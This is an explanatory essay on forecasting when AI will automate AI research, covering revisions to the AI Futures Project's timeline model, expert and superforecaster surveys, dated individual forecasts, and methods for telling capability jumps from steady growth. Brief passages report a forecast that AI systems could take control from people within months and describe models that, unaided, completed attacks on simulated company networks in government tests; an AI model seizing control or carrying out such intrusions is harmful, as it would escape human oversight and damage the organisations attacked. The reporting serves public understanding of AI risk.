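According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*, but the team kept the original dates, partly because they were annoying to change. The article suggests treating the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

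| Date | Forecast after the revision | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2027 is the most likely year. Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) | First publication |
| After June 2025 | Superhuman coder, simpler model with Lifland's inputs: August 2027 becomes November 2029 | Changed model (corrected errors) |
| December 2025 | AC: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) | Mostly a changed model |
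| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), with a similar shift for Lifland | Mostly new evidence |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates. Kokotajlo's chance of SAR before 2029 is 50% | Mostly a changed model |
| November 2026 | SAR: likely in 2027 | New evidence |

**December 2025.** With every input at its median, the old model could give a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed the five-year difference to four changes. Two years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The old model had assumed that a permanent twofold boost to research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, which ignored that ideas get harder to find. Expecting slower growth in compute and staff, counting experiment compute as an input, and updating the parameter estimates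 each added about a year. Only part of the year added by the parameter estimates reflects new data, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected.

**April 2026.** The first-quarter update instead moved the dates earlier. METR's expanded task suite and results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for AC from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which was a judgment about what the trend means.

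In August 2026, the project added two ways to estimate the effective compute AC requires. One extends the trend in coding uplift, as in the small model above, and the other extends the trend in the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The project also began simulating training runs, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

Estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But this agreement is only as reliable as the guesses behind the estimates, and the project acknowledged that its forecasters might have leaned toward inputs that confirmed their existing views. For example, surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that uplift minus 1 doubles about every 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth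 was slower. In the table of nine dates, that choice alone moves AC from November 2027 to May 2028.

The project also had a check that used no simulation. It compared actual progress with the timetable in *AI 2027*, which runs from April 2025 and has AI taking over coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that pace the 1.75 years become 2.7, which puts full coding automation in late 2027. By July the figure was about 75%, which gives mid-2027. (In February they added that slower growth in compute and staff would probably delay things further.)

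Nearly all of the large moves to later dates came from fixing the model, while the large moves to earlier dates came from seeing AI improve. When a forecast moves two years later, it helps to check why, because correcting a bug is not evidence that AI has slowed down.

### The November 2026 update

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the project revised its forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, began by turning METR's findings into a number that they could compare with the model. They took a doubled pace, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Applying the 80% on a log scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.)

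They then checked how likely this had been under the model. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the project's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. On this one measure, the world was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Next they made several simple extrapolations, which don't depend on the full simulation.

| What they extended | Date for SAR | Main assumption |
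|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the inputs vary | Progress continues at its recent pace, with no further speed-up from automation |
| Labor uplift reported by staff, exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff report their uplift accurately, and it keeps growing at the same rate |
| Anthropic's figures for how many tasks are at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The recent shift toward higher levels continues, with no further speed-up |
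| The gain in research uplift from each ECI point | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago | Each point helps by a larger factor than the last, and that factor rises in a straight line |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain an acceleration |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their five similar dates do not independently confirm one another. Several use Anthropic's figures or METR's interpretation of them. The latest date comes from staff surveys, which have tended to exaggerate uplift, although Lifland and colleagues also see reasons why progress could be faster than a plain exponential.

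Finally, they returned to the AI Futures Model and kept only the runs that matched METR's finding, without changing the equations or the input ranges. An invented example with 10,000 runs shows how this works.

| Date of SAR in the run | Runs before filtering | Share that match the new evidence | Runs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 or earlier | 1,000 | 25% | 250 |
| 2028 to 2030 | 3,000 | 3% | 90 |
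| After 2030 | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 |

Only 370 runs, or 3.7%, remain after filtering. The share with SAR by the end of 2027 rises from 10% to 68%, because the runs in which AI already helps a lot in November 2026 are mostly the ones in which everything happens early.

In the real model, the median date for SAR among the surviving runs was February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line projection of research taste because the surviving runs include further speed-up from automation and usually start with better taste. In the middle run, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

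Outsiders can check the second reason, but the evidence so far conflicts. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. In Anthropic's test of research judgment, models rarely improved on a researcher's good decisions. If AI's research taste was still below a median researcher's in September, February 2027 is too early.

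Lifland and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which kept only runs where AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. The dates became later because the May condition excluded most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November, which had been climbing more steeply. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 means that AI's extra contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. In a run that climbed from 1.1 to 1.7, for example, it would have doubled about every two months.

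The authors' final forecasts draw on all of this and on their own judgment. They all now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### What the surprise says about the model

An event with less than a 4% chance under a model can still happen by luck, but it is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the August model was sound, and thought that METR's result had a 30% chance under an alternative. The result should lower their confidence in the August model to about 35%, which is (0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3).

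This weakens the February 2027 date in particular, because that date relies on filtering. Filtering keeps only the settings that reproduce November's speed-up, then assumes the model is right under those settings. If the equations are wrong, the surviving runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons and still give a wrong date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the inputs and the model's structure but reached no firm conclusion.

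Alternatively, METR's figure may be too high. The low end of METR's range and Tadepalli's split between labor and compute both put AI's contribution well below 1.7. Either figure would have fit the model's predictions better, and filtering on either would give later dates. If a forecast changed mainly because of one report and that report turns out to be wrong, the change should be reversed.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the timetable in *AI 2027* with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that AI completed with 80% success were more than 100 times longer in the scenario than at either company. The length of these tasks at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies.

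The world is therefore ahead of *AI 2027* by one measure and far behind it by another. Both can be true if AI speeds up research mainly by doing many short tasks. In that case, a model that uses task length to predict the speed-up would have been too slow, as the AI Futures Model was. The next steps would also be harder to predict, because SAR has to handle long projects too, and AI still seems a long way from that, judging by Naam's figures.

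### Why the dates assume no deliberate slowdown

The November dates, like all of the AI Futures Project's forecasts since August, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Before August, the documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The project considers a purely technical forecast more informative than one that also includes political predictions.

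The forecasters want this assumption to turn out false. They argue that companies are not on track to make a SAR safe, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened and a SAR did not arrive in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong, because it was conditional on the assumption.

To get the overall chance of SAR arriving in 2027, a reader also has to estimate the chance of a political slowdown. If the chance is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Anyone who grades the forecast at the end of 2027 will also have to decide whether a slowdown took place, which could be difficult if companies delay some work for safety reasons and some for lack of chips.

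## Asking experts and forecasters

A few forecasters chose most of the inputs to the simulations. Surveys, panels and interviews collect judgments from more people, including AI researchers at universities and companies, and forecasters with a good record on other subjects. These people's predictions for when human-level AI will arrive range from the next year or two to well into the next century.

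### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, offering $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people who worry about AI would not be especially likely to take part. In all, 2,778 researchers responded, a response rate of about 15%.

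The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts calls this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |

The researchers' median forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period in which ChatGPT came out. The 2016 median was later than the one in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, which gave even odds by about midcentury. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore describes a more consistent shift toward earlier dates than its own figures show. Researchers seem to have changed their forecasts after AI surprised them,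 so their median is a poor guide to future unexpected advances.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest survey wave, from 2024. The rest of its title summarizes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even these respondents answered when AI wrote almost none of the code at a company like Anthropic.

AI Impacts also asked when machines could fully take over four occupations, including AI researcher. On the chart of the 2023 results, the 50% date for AI researchers falls after the date for HLMI (2047) but before the date for automating every occupation (2116). Taken literally, this order is impossible, because machines that do every task better than people could also do an AI researcher's tasks. The answers were also unstable, since among respondents asked for dates, the expected wait for this occupation was about 22 years shorter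 in 2023 than in 2022 (95% interval 9 to 35 years). People skipped this question more often than any other, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that an argument about takeoff was broadly correct. The argument was that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance". Respondents gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. These questions cover all technology, including the kinds that need factories and laboratories, so someone who expected a software intelligence explosion but thought the rest of the economy would lag could have given low numbers.

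### How the wording changes the date

Nobody has explained the 69-year gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years in all three surveys they compared. One difference is that only the question about all tasks (HLMI) told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Also, before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for the four jobs and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about a job that is very hard to automate may have made full automation seem more distant.

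Another difference in wording had a smaller but clearer effect. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years away, while the second group's implied a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned people to the groups at random, so the wording alone doubled the predicted wait. The published date of 2047 combines both groups.

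Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. They first fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then merge the curves. Grace and colleagues used curves with two adjustable numbers, which usually can't pass exactly through three points, then averaged the curves. Other reasonable choices would give different dates from the same answers.

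Wording can also change what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. In 2025 it asked what share of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that the panelists had not estimated this. The average could be 23% if each panelist saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid, or if they were all sure of middling progress that 23% of the panel would call rapid. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

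### What researchers say when they can explain themselves

Surveys rarely show why people choose a date. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

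Most experts described a similar path: AI first speeds up programmers, then does parts of a research project alone, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear way to reach it through small improvements, while academics more often thought AI would need a conceptual breakthrough. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and described much of that work as a huge search through the settings that affect a model.

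Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is close to what the field calls research taste. A PhD student argued that models would struggle here because they learn what is typical in their data, whereas the most valuable ideas are rare exceptions. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Sixteen expressed some doubt about explosive growth for technical reasons, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

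The two groups also work in different cultures. Everyone at the leading companies said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and some said that their leaders encouraged it. One PhD student said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said that they had seen earlier objections to rapid progress fail one after another. They may well know more, since the best evidence is inside the companies, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take those jobs.

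Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The study's abstract gives a higher count for increasing internal use, 17 out of 25, and the breakdown doesn't account for the difference. Those who expected companies to keep the models internal cited competition and scarce compute, while those who expected releases cited the need for revenue. If companies do keep these models internal, academics will have even less evidence for their forecasts.

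The interviews are better for finding arguments than for counting opinions. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. One author alone sorted the comments into themes, and Claude classified people's positions for the charts.

### Experts compared with trained forecasters

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, typically on politics and economics. They know less about AI than the experts but have more practice assigning probabilities to events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two groups' answers to a LEAP survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

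The panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of them would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a system on the market that beats nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

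The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it moves the date with even odds to about 2057, if the panel's median probabilities can be multiplied together and the chance that AGI has arrived rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The definition of AGI is also much broader than SAR, so a panelist could expect automated AI research well before 2050, but only if they also expected a slow takeoff or a long delay before AI could do other work.

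A question about METR's time horizons is easier to check. When the survey opened, the longest task that any measured model completed 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. These answers imply that the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's original estimate. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added the early Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

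The panelists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters, and 2037 among a sample of the general public. The horizon was 3.1 hours in March 2026, so eight hours is about 1.4 doublings away, which a model would reach around January 2027 at the slow rate of seven months per doubling. The horizon would have had to double only about every 20 months to go from the old starting point of 1.5 hours to eight hours in 2030, far more slowly than it has over any long period in METR's data.

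The superforecasters came closer on this question, which is unusual. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier LEAP survey, reports that the two groups mostly forecast similar progress, and that the experts tend to expect more when they differ. Neither kind of expertise therefore clearly leads to earlier forecast dates.

### Dated forecasts from individuals

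After METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, many well-known commentators announced new forecasts. The table lists some of them alongside forecasts from earlier in the year. Several of the forecasts are about different events, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
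| Jack Clark | May 2026 | A leading model trains its successor alone | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI systems take control from people | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Clark thinks that AI can already do much, and perhaps all, of the engineering in AI development. He put the chance for 2027 at only 30% because AI had not yet shown the creativity that some research needs. His two figures imply a 43% chance (0.3 / 0.7) of it happening in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027. He also said that if no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, he will take that as a sign of a fundamental flaw in current methods that people will have to fix.

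Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the most alarming forecast. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. The word "possible" in Christiano's forecast could mean a chance of 5% or 50%, so nobody could prove it wrong if the year passed without such progress. Patel, who interviewed Christiano on his podcast, gave a date that is easier to check, though people would have to agree on what counts as superintelligence.

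Mowshowitz thinks the updates went in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He warns against plans that work only if the crucial events come in 2027, and against plans that assume they will come later.

Sceptics often dispute the mechanism without offering a date of their own. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2018 essay, which Field and colleagues cite, that diminishing returns and other basic constraints would prevent an intelligence explosion. More recently, Naam objected that AI completes much shorter tasks inside companies than *AI 2027* describes. These arguments could be right, but without a date or probability they can't be scored against other forecasts. The LEAP medians are more useful for scoring because they are specific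 enough to check against what happens.

### Forecasting sites and the problem of settling a question

On online forecasting platforms, many people can update their estimates at any time. Grace and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a site where users submit probabilities, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. This median responds to news faster than an annual survey does. However, it depends on the site's own definition of AGI, and it can shift partly because different people are taking part.

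A forecast can depend heavily on the rules for settling the question. A month after OpenAI announced its "automated research intern", the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) gave only a 43% chance that the announcement met the terms of a forecasting question about that goal. The question required a system that OpenAI described as autonomous, and the uncertainty was about what that word meant.

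FutureSearch also estimated a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research before the end of 2027. As of October, DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon listed both thresholds as not reached. The answer will be clear from DeepMind's reports, but a yes requires both that a model reach a threshold and that the company conclude this and report it. A forecaster who expected rapid progress could therefore still give a low number if they thought DeepMind would be slow to report it.

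### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Surveys miss some of the people with the most relevant knowledge. In 2023 AI Impacts compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others, so their lower response rate may have made the survey's date slightly too late. Most other differences between groups had no significant effect on the date.

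Critics have worried about the opposite problem, that people who fear AI are more eager to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that such people are too few to explain the results. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. This eases the worry about bias, but it also means most of the dates come from people who have not studied the question closely. AI Impacts says the forecasts are rough and shouldn't be treated as highly reliable.

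People at AI companies have thought more about this question, but they also have more at stake. Some interviewees pointed out that companies depend on investors and so benefit from exaggerated promises. Clark co-founded a company that is preparing to go public, and a forecast of rapid progress makes its shares more attractive. But some incentives favor later dates. If a company's safety policy imposes extra duties once AI doubles the pace of research, the company has a reason to say that this hasn't happened yet. Academics also have a reason to be cautious, since sounding too excited can lose them funding or respect. Commentators can lose their audience if they sound too calm.

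This makes it worth looking for forecasts that go against the forecaster's interests, and giving more weight to reasons that outsiders can check than to the forecaster's position. It doesn't show that any particular person is insincere.

### When forecasters copy one another

Many forecasts that agree can add little information beyond any one of them. The November forecasts were published within about two weeks of METR's assessment, and several people cited that assessment as a reason for changing their minds. Croxton (2026) reported on November 19, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. A reader who counted each forecast as separate support would be counting METR's judgment several times.

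Averaging forecasts helps less when forecasters share errors. If ten forecasters are typically wrong by two years, and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by 0.6 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, because everyone relies on the same report and reads the same blogs, the average is typically wrong by 1.8 years. Asking a hundred more people who use the same sources would barely reduce the error.

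Mowshowitz similarly complains that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were describing their own pace of development, instead of waiting for METR to confirm it. If he is right, the sudden agreement in November reflects when short timelines became respectable more than what happened that month. But METR's report did contain new evidence, and it is reasonable to wait for outsiders to check a company's statements about itself.

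Interviewees in Field et al. also said that their colleagues tended to agree with them. This applies to sceptics as much as to believers, so the sceptical consensus that some academics describe isn't independent evidence either. Asking people for private estimates before they see anyone else's would reduce the problem, but not remove the influence of what they have already read.

### How past forecasts turned out

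The best-known forecasting errors are underestimates of AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes benchmark forecasts from the early 2020s in which professional forecasters underestimated progress and AI experts underestimated it even more. It also cites ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of abstract reasoning, on which the best general models went from 0% to 5% in four years before OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024. Such examples show that large surprises happen, but they leave out the tests on which progress was slow.

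We can now check some of the milestones in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could take a one-sentence instruction, download an open language model and train it to do better on a chosen test. Clark reports that by March 2026, AI agents doing this kind of work achieved about half as much improvement as human researchers at leading companies. The milestone required only some improvement, so AI reached it before 2028.

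The respondents may also have been too cautious about mathematics. They expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem. In May 2026 Clark described a team of mathematicians who had used a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. The team got 13 solutions and considered one of them interesting. The result was modest, but it came less than three years after the survey.

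Researchers have also been too optimistic. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and later surveys, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 than respondents in 2016 had. Those tasks included physical ones, such as folding laundry. It would therefore be a mistake to move every forecast earlier, and researchers' accuracy on one kind of task may not predict their accuracy on another.

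Forecasters who follow AI closely have recently done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which people forecast the year's developments in advance. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecasts were about right for benchmark scores, too low for AI companies' revenue, and too high for how much the public would care about AI. The same people's median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, which is 17 years earlier than the 2023 AI Impacts date. (That survey's definition also includes physical work.)

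Their success with benchmarks is only weak evidence for the 2030 date. They had to predict scores one year ahead on existing tests, where extending a trend works well. To predict when AI would automate research, they also had to judge which scores would be high enough and how fast AI would gain research taste, and the 2025 results didn't test either judgment.

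## Telling a jump from fast steady growth

People call AI progress sudden in three different cases. In a discontinuity, a single advance brings as much progress as many years would have brought at the earlier rate. Progress can also speed up, so that advances come faster from then on, though none is far ahead of the last. And steady progress can cross a threshold that people care about, such as the point at which a program finally runs.

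These events come with different amounts of warning. Forecasters can't predict a discontinuity by extending the trend. A steeper curve becomes visible after a few more data points. Forecasters may be able to predict a threshold crossing years ahead if someone measures the gradual progress leading up to it.

### Counting years of progress

AI Impacts, the project that surveys AI researchers, developed a test for discontinuities while studying older technologies. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation, which amounts to

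size in years = gain / earlier gain per year − years since the last data point

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was so clear that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation.

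In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on the ECI. The previous high was 169, by GPT-6 Astra, and the trend was 14 points a year. At that rate, five points is about four months of progress, before subtracting the short time between the two models. That is fast, but even a moderate discontinuity would have required a gain of about 140 points. The index rose by only 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Fable 5.2.

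Five points is also within the error of some scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which is as wide as six months of progress. Scores also shift a little as new results come in, because Epoch AI fits them all together. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 there and 153 in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page comparing several models.

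AI Impacts chose its cutoffs for things like ships and bridges, and they are too coarse for AI. A release that gained 28 points would bring two years of progress at once and upset most of the forecasts described so far, yet it wouldn't count as a jump. A forecaster can keep the same calculation but use a smaller cutoff, such as one year of progress.

### When the curve steepens

According to Epoch AI, the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If the index now rises by 14 points a year, the old rate was about 7.4. Two years at the new rate add 28 points, which would have taken 3.8 years at the old one. Someone who compared only the first and last models from those two years would find almost two extra years of progress and might call it a jump, even if no single release was more than a few months ahead.

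A single surprising result could be a jump or the start of a steeper curve, so AI Impacts generally keeps the old trend after one such result and starts a new one after two in a row.

Claude Mythos Preview was a surprise of this kind. On Anthropic's version of the index, it looked like six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates using Epoch AI's version placed it on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't repeat. He could not rule out a lasting acceleration, so he listed results to watch for.

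One was the model's 80% time horizon, which he expected to be about six hours if the acceleration was real. METR measured 3.1 hours for the early version. Another was whether the next big releases would beat the ECI trend. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 161, but extending the trend from Gemini 3 Pro gives 162. Both results suggested that progress was on trend.

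Then the record rose from 161 to 174 between June and November, which is 11 months of progress in about five. Changes in how Epoch AI estimates the scores might explain a small part of that rise. Ruling out an acceleration in June, after two reassuring results, would have been too early.

### Pass-or-fail tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released months earlier, never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The test for discontinuities doesn't work here, because a series of zeros gives no earlier rate of progress to compare with the new result.

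AISI builds these networks, called cyber ranges, as chains of steps that an attacker must complete in order. If a model has the same independent chance of success at every step, its chance of finishing is that chance raised to the power of the number of steps. The table shows the result for a chain of 32 steps.

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
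| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99.5% | 30 | 85% |

Between the second row and the last, the success rate at each step rises by less than 10 percentage points, but the chance of finishing the attack rises from almost nothing to 85%. Counting only finished attacks would hide most of the early progress.

AISI reported a similar pattern on an easier network, which does have 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average but never finished. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, completed 22 on average and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. The table is only a rough guide because real steps differ in difficulty. For a model that averages 16 steps, it predicts about a one-in-five chance of finishing.

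Hidden gradual progress may not fully explain the result on the hardest network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that time horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. If each doubling halves the failure rate at every step, raising the chance of finishing from 10% to 90% would take about four and a half doublings, or 21 months, regardless of the number of steps. OpenAI needed only a few months. Progress may have been faster than AISI estimated in February, as results from newer models had already suggested. Or a few hard steps may have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra was skilled enough to complete them.

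Tests with more than two possible results show a smaller difference between these models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares them on hacking challenges that use real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for the older model to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. GPT-6 Astra was much better, but the older model's success rate was already well above zero on the easy and hard challenges.

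Even a test with a graded score can show a leap that a broader measure doesn't. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved under 10% of the hardest tier and that Fable 5 solved 88%. On the ECI, which is broader, the two models score 152 and 161, a difference of just under eight months of progress. Anthropic released them about seven months apart.

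Either small differences in ability produce large differences in scores on this test, or Anthropic's models improved much more at hard mathematics than at most other things. The second possibility matters for AI research automation because that also depends on particular skills, and a real jump in one of them might barely change a broad index.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued over a similar question a few years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. In one example, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on arithmetic problems stayed close to zero up to about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then rose sharply.

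Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these leaps came from how researchers scored the answers. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50% of the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77% of the time. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the arithmetic results rose smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both of which give little or no credit for near misses.

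Later work supported parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain point. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this let the researchers predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

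Forecasters can therefore use smoother scoring to see a jump coming, but the jump still matters. A program that is 95% correct may not run at all, and a company can't hand a project to an AI that gets only most of the way through. A forecaster should predict when AI will succeed on the pass-or-fail measure, using the smoother one to estimate the date.

### Jumps in older technologies

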